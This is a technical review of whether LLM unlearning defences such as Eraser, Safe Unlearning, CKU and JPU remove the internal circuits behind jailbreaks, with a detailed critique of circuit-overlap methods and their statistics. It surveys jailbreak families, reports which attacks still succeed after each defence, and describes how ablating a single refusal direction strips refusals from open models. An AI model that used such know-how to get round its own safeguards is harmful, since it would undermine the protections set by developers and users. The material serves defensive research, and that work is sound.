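# Measuring whether unlearning removes the mechanisms behind jailbreaks, via circuit overlap

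## Background: jailbreaks, unlearning and circuits

Developers train large language models (LLMs) to refuse requests for harmful material, such as instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Machine unlearning, one of the defences against jailbreaks, is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a model while keeping the rest. If the model can no longer produce the harmful answer, disguising the question should not help an attacker.

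An erased model, meaning any model after unlearning, whether or not the knowledge is gone, often resists jailbreaks that used to work. A failed attack doesn't show whether unlearning removed the mechanism that produced the harmful answer or only blocked it, because both look the same from outside. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Behavioural suppression stops the model from giving the answer under ordinary prompting. Representation-level attenuation also weakens the internal encoding of the material. True forgetting leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the data in question. The survey covers work up to mid-2026 and focuses on methods that use gradients (the signals used in training to adjust each weight). None of the methods it reviews reaches true forgetting, which is hard even to check because retraining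 a model with billions of weights costs too much.

Researchers therefore look for partial evidence inside the model, for example by comparing circuits. A circuit is the set of model components, or connections between them, found to drive a given behaviour. Researchers can trace the circuit that leads from a direct harmful request (a harmful question asked plainly) to a harmful answer, trace the one that leads from a jailbreak to the same answer, and measure how much the two overlap. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) applied this comparison to erased models while developing a defence called Jailbreak Path Unlearning.

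### Kinds of jailbreak

Five kinds of attack recur in this literature.

- **Optimised suffixes** are strings of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program finds with the help of the model's gradients and adds to the end of the request.
- **Role-play templates** place the request in a ready-made scenario in which the model plays a character without scruples.
- **Rewriting by another model** uses a second LLM to rephrase the request, in some versions over many rounds, until the target complies.
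- **Code or cipher wrapping** hides the request inside a programming task or an encoding.
- **Changed decoding settings** leave the request alone and alter how the software picks each word of the model's output.

The usual measure of all five is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts judged to have produced a harmful answer.

### Unlearning as a defence

The older defence is refusal training, in which developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* why it generalises badly. When they plotted a model's internal states, disguised versions of a harmful question were far from the plain version, so training the model to refuse the plain version did little to make it refuse the others. Unlearning instead targets the harmful answers, which clustered together.

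Wang and colleagues write the general objective of such defences as

L(θ) = L_forget(D_f) + λ · L_retain(D_r)

Here θ is the model's weights. The forget set, D_f, contains harmful questions with harmful answers, and the retain set, D_r, contains ordinary text. Training minimizes L. The forget loss falls as the harmful answers become less likely, the retain loss falls as the model does better on ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Three methods that appear throughout the later literature implement this objective differently.

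Eraser dates from April 2024. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, used gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse: instead of raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target text, it lowers it. They took the harmful answers from a publicly available model without safety training, and surrounded each question with random text to imitate a jailbreak. Their full objective is

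L = max(0, γ + L_forget) + L_retain + L_refuse

where L_forget is the average log-probability of the harmful answers, a negative number that sinks as forgetting proceeds. Once it drops below −γ, the first term is zero and forgetting stops, while the other two terms go on repairing the model. L_retain holds the model close to its original predictions on harmless questions about things named in the harmful answers, since a model that forgets how to misuse a chemical may also forget its uses in food preservation. L_refuse holds it close to its original refusals.

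On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, Eraser cut the success rate of one role-play template from 19.61% to 0.57%. As a control, Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with random tokens and trained on the forget loss alone. The success rate still fell, to 5.38%, and the model's average score on general benchmarks dropped from 63.59 to 61.65. When they restored the other two terms and kept the random tokens, the success rate went back up to 19.03%. The harmful content therefore does matter to Eraser's result. But a model can also become resistant by getting worse at following instructions, so a low success rate does not by itself show that the model forgot anything harmful.

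Safe Unlearning followed in July 2024. Zhang and colleagues replaced plain gradient ascent with a loss modelled on negative preference optimisation:

L_forget = −log σ(−β r), with r = log(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the harmful answer, and P_old is the probability that the original model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to r is β·σ(βr), which shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than it was, so the push to forget fades on its own, without a cap like Eraser's. The method also adds a retain loss on ordinary dialogues and a loss that trains the model to refuse the harmful questions.

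Safe Unlearning did well on 100 questions the model had not seen, after training on only 100 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 67.8% of the time against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 54.3% after refusal training and 0.8% after Safe Unlearning. Attacks in which another model rewrote the request still succeeded 15% of the time, mostly on open-ended requests such as persuasive articles, where the harm does not depend on a single body of facts.

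It is less clear that this is a loss of knowledge in the everyday sense. Zhang and colleagues define "harmful knowledge" as everything needed to create a harmful response, even a racist joke. They also found that training made stock openings such as "Here's a plan" far less likely after harmful questions, though a similar opening survived after a harmless one. The model may therefore have lost the habit of starting harmful answers without losing the facts needed to complete them.

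In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (CKU), Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) protect ordinary ability by freezing part of the network instead of using a separate retain loss. They score the weights in the feed-forward layers, where many researchers locate stored facts, by their importance to ordinary instructions. They then freeze the highest-scoring share (80% worked best) and update the rest by gradient ascent on harmful answers. The objective is L = max(0, λ + L_forget), where λ is a stopping threshold like Eraser's γ, unlike the λ in the general formula, which weighs one loss against another.

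CKU lowered the success rates of most attacks, but attacks that change the decoding settings remained a problem. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their success rate fell from 19% to 7% with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in place, but only from 92% to 71% without it. This suggests that much of the harmful behaviour survived, but does not prove it, because Li and colleagues counted any answer without the usual words of refusal as a success, even if it was garbled.

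Scoring rules of this kind also make rates hard to compare across papers. For the same untreated model, role-play template and set of questions, Lu and colleagues report a rate of 19.61%, while Li and colleagues report 3.27%. Part of the gap may arise because Lu and colleagues asked another LLM to grade harmfulness, while Li and colleagues searched for keywords.

Some claims about unlearning are stronger than any such rate could support. In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) neutralise selected parts of the feed-forward layers and call the resulting forgetting irreversible. That claim is about the model's internals, so testing it requires some account of the model's parts.

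### Transformer components and circuits

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. A transformer turns text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice:

x → x + a → x + a + m

The first addition, a, comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The second, m, comes from the feed-forward network, also called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every next token. Since every component adds to the same stream, researchers can change one contribution and observe the effect on the output.

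*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) finds circuits by treating the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The search starts at the output and works backwards. At each step it overwrites the value at a node or edge, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. The connections that change the output when overwritten form the circuit.

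Ablation, the simplest kind of overwriting, switches a component off by setting its activation (its output on a given input) to zero or to its average over many inputs. Either choice can put the model in a state it would never reach on real text, and the resulting damage may then reflect that unusual state more than the component's role. Activation patching partly avoids this problem by copying in an activation from another run or another model.

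Suppose a model answers prompt A and refuses prompt B. A researcher copies one head's activation from the run on A into the run on B. If the answer now appears, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Copying the head's activation from B into A instead tests whether its original activation was necessary for the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two tests are not symmetric. For instance, if two heads do the same job, either one may be sufficient to produce the answer even though neither is necessary.

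Researchers also test the circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and checking how well the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any such test, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace them with and which token positions to ablate. A circuit therefore always depends on the procedure used to find it, so overlap between a harmful circuit (found on direct harmful requests) and a jailbreak circuit (found on jailbreak prompts) means little unless the same procedure produced both.

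### Knowledge, recognition and refusal

Unlearning might change at least three things in a model: the harmful knowledge needed to write the answer, the recognition that a request is harmful, and the decision to refuse. A change in any of them can defeat a jailbreak, but only a change in the first is forgetting. Eraser and Safe Unlearning train refusal alongside the forget loss, so their jailbreak success rates reflect both forgetting and refusal. When Lu and colleagues removed the refusal term from Eraser, the jailbreak success rate under the role-play template rose from 0.57% to 2.88%.

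*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives the clearest evidence that refusal is separate from knowledge. A direction here is a line through the space of residual-stream vectors, usually computed as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablating one such direction nearly eliminated refusal, and the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, using knowledge that safety training had not removed.

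Recognizing harm is also separable from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025) identifies a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. The researchers describe their main test in a forum post, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. They took harmless instructions, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the model's activations along one direction or the other. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

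The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the refusal direction may simply promote words of refusal such as "No", as the researchers agreed in reply to a reader's comment. The model's answer might therefore have stayed "No" even if its judgement of harm had changed. The first result does not have this problem, and it shows that the harmfulness direction does something other than produce refusals.

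Two papers from 2026 place harm detection and refusal in different parts of the network. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to chat and to refuse. Before post-training, a simple classifier could already detect harmfulness from the models' activations, most easily from early attention. Post-training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect, but it strengthened the feed-forward layers' push towards refusal in all 18 pairs. The median share of that push coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Patching experiments supported a link between early attention and the later feed-forward layers. Interventions on early attention shifted the model towards or away from refusal, and restoring the later feed-forward outputs to their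 original values removed much of the shift. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar division in a multilingual model, with harm detected in the middle layers and refusal produced in the late ones, along nearly perpendicular directions.

Models seem to differ in how much of their understanding feeds into refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal in the open model OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content the model uses to judge right and wrong. Ablating OLMo-3's refusal direction ended refusals but left its moral judgement almost unchanged. Refusal in Llama appeared to draw on broader moral content, though the full causal test covered only OLMo-3.

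Jailbreaks exploit these separations in different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B while it processed successful attacks. A role-play attack suppressed only the refusal signal, and a code-wrapping attack suppressed both. PAIR, an attack that uses another model to rewrite the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. Weng and colleagues report almost the opposite for PAIR, with harmfulness still partly readable and only a weak push towards refusal. The two teams studied different models and used different methods. *HARC* projected activations onto fixed directions, while Weng and colleagues read the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. Which stage an attack appears to disable may therefore depend on how researchers measure it.

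## How the overlap between two circuits is computed

Researchers compute the overlap in five steps. They choose the prompts, choose the output to explain, score every component by its contribution to that output, keep the highest-scoring fraction of components as the circuit, and compare the two circuits layer by layer. Choices at each step can change the measured overlap.

### Choosing the prompts

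The direct harmful requests and the jailbreak prompts should ask for the same things, because a difference in subject could lower the overlap on its own. Even then, some mismatch is unavoidable, since a role-play template or a programming task adds text that the model has to process whatever the request is. The components that process this text can end up in the jailbreak circuit, and putting harmless requests into the same template would show how many of them do.

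Researchers also have to decide whether to include failed jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues used successful jailbreaks when they compared circuits in a model erased with Eraser. They compared these with direct requests, which an erased model will usually refuse, so the harmful circuit for those requests leads to an answer the model is unlikely to give. The calculation still works because a language model assigns a score to every possible next token, including those it does not output.

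### Choosing the output to explain

Tracing a circuit requires a single number that measures the behaviour. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a circuit study of a different behaviour, stresses that the results depend on the choice of number. Wang and colleagues use the logit of the token "Sure", which is the model's raw score for that token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. They chose it because successful jailbreaks typically make the model open with an affirmative phrase. One token's score is also much easier to trace than a whole answer.

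Tracing a single logit can mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that raises all of them will appear to promote "Sure" without affecting what the model writes. Many circuit studies avoid this by tracing the difference between two logits. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) uses one token that stands for refusal and another that stands for compliance. It finds the direction inside the model that separates harmful from safe prompts and takes the tokens that align best with its two ends, rather than picking the pair by hand.

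Each of these numbers describes the start of the answer. "Sure" can open a reply about explosives or fraud, and it contains none of the facts either reply needs. A circuit traced to "Sure" therefore consists of components that start compliance, and different components may supply the harmful content.

An experiment on unlearning ordinary facts suggests that the difference matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-7B to forget which athletes play basketball, and limited the training to components they had located in different ways. When they located the components by attribution patching, which traces back from the output, the trained model never gave the right answer in the format used for training, but it still chose correctly 76.7% of the time in a multiple-choice test. Training only the early MLP layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport,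 which they had identified by manual analysis, reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 11.0%. They had expected this pattern, reasoning that tracing from the output favours components that extract and format an answer over those that look it up.

In that experiment, the circuit was traced to the fact itself. "Sure" is one step further from the facts, so a circuit traced to it seems even less likely to include the place where the model looks them up. Wang and colleagues also trace paths only from the middle layers to the last, so their search cannot find anything earlier. In Gemma-7B, the lookup layers for athletes' sports were layers 2 to 7, though harmful instructions are more complicated and a different model may store them elsewhere.

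Tracing a longer stretch of text would make the circuit reflect the content more closely. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, prepared their examples of refusals in two versions, one with the full response and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to make it refuse or comply. They calculate scores at every position in the response, skip positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose the same next token, and average the scores at the rest, so that routine words don't dilute the result. A similar calculation on the text of a harmful answer would be more relevant to unlearning.

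### Scoring the components

Testing components by ablation would require a separate model run for each one, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients instead. What counts as a component varies between the resulting attribution scores.

**SNIP** scores single weights. Wei and colleagues, who took it from research on shrinking networks, define it as

I(W) = |W · ∂L/∂W|

where W is one weight and L is the loss, here the negative log-probability of the chosen response. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W · ∂L/∂W. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, removing it would raise the loss by roughly 0.1, and its score is 0.1. The researchers take the absolute value for each example and then average over the examples.

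Because of the absolute value, a weight that makes the response more likely and one that makes it less likely can get the same score. SNIP also considers each weight with all the others in place, so two weights that do the same job can both score low. Nor does a list of important weights show whether information passes from one to another. (Wei and colleagues call these single weights "neurons", although a neuron in the usual sense has thousands of weights.)

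**Edge attribution patching** scores connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed it as a fast approximation to activation patching. For a connection from component u to a later component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where z is the output of u on the original prompt and z′ is its output on a contrasting prompt. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by the sensitivity of the loss to v's input. It estimates what would happen if v alone received u's output from the contrasting prompt while everything else stayed the same. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, already has 32,491 of them.

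The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) describes a variant that scores whole components. It uses the gradient at u's own output instead of the gradient at v's input, so a single score covers every route out of u. Scoring connections therefore gives a finer comparison between circuits. If the model uses the same attention head for a direct request and a jailbreak but sends the head's output to different places, the head would count as shared under component scores, although connection scores would show two routes.

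The method needs a suitable contrasting prompt, which is easy to find for simple grammar. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, contrast "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which differ by one letter but require different verbs. Jailbreaks have no obvious contrasting prompt. Comparing a jailbreak with a harmless request in the same template would isolate something different from comparing it with the plain harmful request. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, in *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, nevertheless applied edge attribution patching to affirmative answers to jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ablating the circuits found with this method and a second one cut attack success by up to 80%.

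The approximation can also be poor. On one small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their scores and the true effects of activation patching (R² = 0.27). One cause is that the gradient describes the loss only near the original activation. If the loss is flat there but steep on the way to the contrasting activation, a connection that matters gets a score close to zero. Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. They used five points, and Cheng and colleagues used ten. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) offers an alternative that keeps the formula for connections but takes the gradients from a modified version of the model.

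**Inter-layer gradient integration** (IGI) scores a group of neurons together, with at least one from each layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use it to find neurons that hold information the model should forget. They adapted it from a study of image classifiers by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, where the formula is

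IGI = Σₙ aₙ · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αa₁, …, αa_N)/∂wₗ dα

Here aₙ is the normal activation of the chosen neuron in layer n, wₗ is the activation that varies in layer l, and F is the probability of the chosen output. The calculation scales the activations of all the chosen neurons together from zero (α = 0) to normal (α = 1) and adds up the gradients along the way. A search then builds the path one layer at a time. It tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score. In each later layer, it does the same, scoring each neuron in combination with the neurons already chosen. The search never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss the best combination.

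The argument for scoring neurons together is that a neuron may pass on essential information without having much effect by itself. Li, Li and colleagues tested this by keeping only the top-scoring neurons in each layer and setting the rest to zero. When they chose neurons as paths, the model's performance began to recover above about 32 neurons per layer and peaked at around 512. When they chose neurons individually, performance came close to that peak only at around 8,192. This is reasonable evidence that the joint score finds neurons that work together, although it comes from one multimodal model and one benchmark.

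However, the formula is flawed because its inner sum is the same for every n, which makes the score the group's total activation multiplied by its total gradient. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and no effect on the output, while another has an activation of 0.1 and a constant gradient of 1. Switching both off lowers the output by 0.1, but the formula gives (10 + 0.1) × (0 + 1) = 10.1. Ordinary integrated gradients would multiply each activation by its own gradient and give the correct 0.1. A very active neuron can therefore be included in a path without influencing the output. The score also doesn't measure whether the neuron chosen in one layer sends anything to the neuron chosen in the next, so the chosen neurons may not form a path. It also leaves out attention heads.

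The **flow score** is a cheaper substitute for IGI. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues needed to find new paths repeatedly during training, and IGI was too slow for that. They define the flow score of a neuron as

Flow = |W| · |A · ∇A|

where A is the neuron's activation, ∇A is the gradient of the "Sure" logit with respect to that activation, and W is its weight. The product A · ∇A estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, just as SNIP does for a weight. Multiplying by |W| is harder to justify. The activation already reflects the neuron's incoming weights and the gradient already reflects its outgoing ones, so the weight counts twice.

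More importantly, the flow score rates each neuron separately. It drops the sum that links the layers in IGI, so its "path" is a list of individually high-scoring neurons from the middle of the model to the end. In this respect, it is closer to SNIP than to the method it approximates. This difference matters for reading *JPU*, which uses SNIP and IGI to measure overlap in erased models and the flow score to decide which parts of the model to train.

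### Keeping the top fraction and comparing layers

To turn scores into a circuit, researchers need a cut-off. The simplest rule keeps a fixed share of the components in each layer, such as the top 5%. Two circuits then have the same size in every layer, which makes them easy to compare. But every layer contributes the same share, even if none of its components matter to the behaviour. He and colleagues instead rank the scores and cut at the largest gap between consecutive scores, so the circuit's size can vary with the data.

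The high-scoring components also include some that the model needs for any fluent text. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest scores for safe refusals, the model's average accuracy on general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They then excluded weights that also ranked high on ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues make a similar correction during training by subtracting each neuron's flow score on ordinary prompts. Without such a correction, two circuits may overlap largely because both contain the components needed to write English.

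The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index. For circuits A and B,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits.

In one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the MLP has 11,008 neurons, so a circuit that keeps the top 5% contains 550 of them. If two such circuits share half their neurons, or 275, their union contains 550 + 550 − 275 = 825 neurons and the IoU is 275/825 = 0.33. If they share only 110, the union contains 990 and the IoU is 0.11.

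Even unrelated circuits will share some neurons. Suppose each circuit keeps a fraction p of the n neurons in a layer, and the two choices have nothing to do with each other. Any given neuron has a probability p of being in one circuit and p² of being in both. The circuits therefore share about p²n neurons, and the expected IoU is approximately

p²n / (pn + pn − p²n) = p / (2 − p)

With p = 0.05, this comes to about 27 shared neurons and an IoU of 0.026. The number shared by chance would usually fall between about 18 and 37. An IoU of 0.11 means four times as many shared neurons as chance would produce.

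The cut-off changes both the chance level and the measured overlap, but not always in the same direction. The last column below describes a hypothetical pair of circuits that have the same 110 strongest neurons and are otherwise unrelated.

| Share kept | Neurons in each circuit | IoU by chance | IoU of the invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 550 | 0.026 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 1,101 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
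| 20% | 2,202 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 5,504 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The same pair looks identical at a 1% cut-off and almost unrelated at 50%. An IoU of 0.33 is substantial overlap at a 5% cut-off but exactly the chance level at 50%. An overlap figure therefore means little without its cut-off, and a curve across several cut-offs is more informative than any single value.

In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues train the "top-p%" of connections and set p to 0.05. Taken literally, this means 0.05%, or about 6 neurons in a layer of 11,008. If they mean a fraction, it is 5%, or about 550 neurons. This cut-off governs training, and the overlap measurements need not use it. If they did, the difference would matter a great deal, because with only 6 neurons in each circuit, a single shared neuron would raise the IoU from 0 to 0.09.

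IoU can also be low when one circuit lies entirely inside a larger one. If one circuit contains 200 neurons and the other contains the same 200 plus 350 more, their IoU is only 0.36. Cheng and colleagues instead divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 here. Their measure is suited to testing whether one circuit lies inside another, but its values are not interchangeable with IoU. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.9 on their measure corresponds to an IoU of 0.82.

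Researchers usually calculate the IoU for each layer and plot the results, because an average over the whole model could hide that two circuits differ in the middle layers and converge near the output. Some convergence is expected when both circuits lead to the same token, such as "Sure", since the last layers have to raise that token's score in either case.

### Four circuits, before and after unlearning

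To learn what unlearning changed, researchers need circuits from the original model as well as the erased one. That gives four:

- **Harmful-before**, from direct harmful requests in the original model.
- **Jailbreak-before**, from jailbreak prompts in the original model.
- **Harmful-after**, from direct harmful requests in the erased model.
- **Jailbreak-after**, from jailbreak prompts in the erased model.

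The overlap between harmful-after and jailbreak-after shows whether the erased model uses the same components for both kinds of prompt. Testing whether jailbreaks still use the components that originally produced harmful answers requires a different comparison, between jailbreak-after and harmful-before.

One of the two overlaps can be high while the other is low. Suppose unlearning diverts direct requests to new components but leaves the old ones intact, and jailbreaks still use the old ones. Jailbreak-after will then overlap heavily with harmful-before and very little with harmful-after. Anyone who compared only the two "after" circuits would miss that the original mechanism had survived in full. If unlearning instead moves both kinds of prompt onto the same new components, the two "after" circuits will overlap heavily, and jailbreak-after will overlap little with harmful-before.

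Wang, Jian and colleagues compare the circuits for successful jailbreaks and direct requests in the erased model, so both circuits are measured after unlearning. They nevertheless call the harmful circuit the "erased" region, which assumes that direct requests still run through the components that carried them before unlearning. Measuring the overlap between the harmful circuits before and after unlearning would test that assumption.

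Comparing harmful-before with jailbreak-before also gives a baseline from the original model. Jailbreaks and direct requests may have used different components from the start, in which case the overlap would have been low even before unlearning. A second baseline comes from computing the same circuit twice on different samples of prompts. If two harmful circuits from the same model have an IoU of only 0.6, we can expect an IoU of at most about 0.6 between a harmful circuit and a jailbreak circuit.

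The two models can be compared because unlearning usually adjusts existing weights without adding or rearranging neurons, so each neuron in the erased model has a counterpart in the original. However, a neuron may do something different after training, and IoU measures only the overlap in neurons' positions. A fair before-and-after comparison also requires the same requests, scoring method, target output and cut-off for all four circuits. Using only successful jailbreaks makes this harder, because fewer attacks succeed after unlearning and those that do may be of a different kind. Restricting both jailbreak circuits to prompts that succeed in both models would avoid the mismatch, but it would exclude every attack that unlearning had stopped.

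## The direct comparison of unlearned models

Wang and colleagues presented Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They measure circuit overlap in a Llama-2 model unlearned with Eraser to explain why some jailbreaks still work on it, then measure it in a model trained with JPU to argue that their method has fixed the problem.

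### Circuits in a model erased with Eraser

Wang and colleagues studied jailbreaks that still succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat after unlearning with Eraser. They used SNIP, which scores weights one at a time, to find the weights that mattered most for these jailbreaks and the weights that mattered most for direct harmful requests. The two sets barely overlapped in the middle layers. The researchers had expected a high overlap, presumably because a jailbreak asks for the same content as the direct request. They concluded that jailbreaks succeed by using parameters that unlearning missed.

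Wang and colleagues then traced circuits with inter-layer gradient integration (IGI), which scores neurons from several layers together. From the middle of the model to the last layers, the circuits for different jailbreaks gradually converged with the harmful circuit. Together, the two findings suggest that a jailbreak begins in components that Eraser left alone and later joins the route from a direct harmful request to a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues call the jailbreak's whole route a jailbreak path, and they think existing unlearning methods fail because they leave such paths in place.

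This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The text gives no overlap values for either finding, and the paper doesn't report the same comparison for the original Llama-2, so the low overlap may predate Eraser. The contrast between middle and late layers is also hard to interpret because the scoring method changes between them. If SNIP also showed convergence in the late layers, we could be more confident that the contrast comes from the model rather than the scoring method.

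Wang and colleagues use the harmful circuit to infer which parameters Eraser erased and which are "non-erased parameters". Eraser doesn't select particular neurons to erase. Lu and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to whole weight matrices. One could measure directly which weights Eraser changed by subtracting the original weights from the new ones.

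### How JPU works

Wang and colleagues describe defence as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

min_θ max_π E[L_p(Φ(x))] + λ · L_u(D_r)

Here π is the attacker's strategy for producing jailbreak prompts x, and Φ(x) is the path that x activates. L_p penalises paths that lead to harmful output, and L_u is a retain loss on ordinary text. The attacker looks for prompts that activate the most vulnerable paths, and the defender adjusts the weights θ to close them. JPU approximates this contest by repeating three steps.

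The training prompts come from an attack buffer, a pool of about 200 jailbreaks. A third use code wrapping, a third come from attacks that mutate or rewrite templates, and a third use optimised suffixes. All ask questions from AdvB-Short, a set of 50 harmful questions. In each round, the researchers sample prompts from the buffer and calculate the model's loss on a stock refusal such as "I cannot assist". A high loss means the model is unlikely to refuse in those words. They keep only the prompts with a loss above 0.5 and add random variations of them, so the model trains on prompts it currently handles badly.

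This loss is only a rough guide to whether an attack works. If it is an average per token, a value of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6 for each token of the stock phrase. A model that would refuse politely with different wording could easily exceed the threshold.

Next, they choose which parts of the model to train. For every feed-forward neuron from the middle layers to the last, they calculate a flow score, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the token "Sure". They subtract the neuron's score on ordinary prompts and build a mask from the top p% of connections by this difference, with p = 0.05. They recompute the mask in every round. In their plot of different values of p, they label the axis in percent, which suggests that they mean 0.05% and not 5%. Smaller values weakened the defence and much larger ones reduced general ability.

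The last step is the training itself, which combines three losses:

L = L_h + β · L_s + λ · L_u, with β = 4 and λ = 1

L_h trains the model to answer jailbreaks with a standard refusal. L_s pulls the model's internal representation of a jailbreak towards a "safety anchor", the centre of a set of reference representations that stand for safe behaviour. L_u preserves performance on ordinary text. The weights change according to

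θ ← θ − η · [M ⊙ ∇(L_h + β · L_s) + λ · ∇L_u]

where η is the size of the step and M is the mask, which cancels the update for every unmarked connection. The mask doesn't apply to the utility loss, so L_u can change weights anywhere in the model. JPU therefore concentrates its safety training on the path but doesn't confine all of its changes to it.

Unlike the forget losses in Eraser and Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), none of these losses lowers the probability of a harmful answer's text. JPU aims to remove the behaviour of complying with disguised requests, and its objective does not target the facts in a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues describe the method as reprogramming the circuitry rather than destroying it.

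### The overlap after JPU

To check whether JPU had changed the model's internals, Wang and colleagues repeated the IGI comparison on the trained Llama-2. They used attacks from MIX-JAIL, a benchmark they built from about 70,000 jailbreak prompts. For each layer from about 10 to 30 (the model has 32), they calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the jailbreak circuit and the harmful circuit and averaged it over the attacks. The overlap was consistently lower in the JPU model than in the Eraser model. They conclude that JPU repaired the jailbreak paths "at the structural level".

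The plot compares the JPU model with the Eraser model but has no curve for untreated Llama-2, so it can't show whether JPU lowered the overlap. If the original model's overlap was already as low as the JPU model's, for example, the gap would mean that Eraser had raised the overlap and JPU had left it unchanged.

The appendices cover how the benchmark was built, the attack buffer, the training settings and the full algorithm. They don't give the IoU for each attack, the number of prompts behind each curve, the share of neurons kept in each circuit or the overlap expected by chance. Without the last two, the height of either curve has no clear meaning. The gap between the curves is easier to interpret if both use the same cut-off, which they probably do.

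It is also unclear which jailbreaks went into the curves. The earlier analysis used only successful ones, and Wang and colleagues say they followed the same methodology here. But 14.76% of MIX-JAIL prompts succeeded against the Eraser model and only 4.44% against the JPU model, so JPU's curve would be based on less than a third as many prompts. For CodeChameleon, a code-wrapping attack in the benchmark, JPU's success rate in a separate test was 0.0%, which would leave no successful prompts to trace. If they instead included failed jailbreaks, most of JPU's circuits come from prompts that the model refused. Either way, some of the gap may come from differences in the prompts.

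### Attack success rates

Wang and colleagues also tested JPU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared its attack success rates (ASRs) with those of several other defences. Apart from MIX-JAIL, they used four attacks. AIM is the role-play template from the Eraser experiments. GCG optimises a suffix, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the decoding attack changes only the decoding settings. AdvBench contains 520 harmful questions, and AdvExtent contains 417 differently worded questions on the same topics. The table gives the ASR in percent.

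| Attack and questions | Llama-2 | Eraser | CKU | JPU | Llama-3 | Eraser | CKU | JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, AdvBench | 3.27 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 3.08 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
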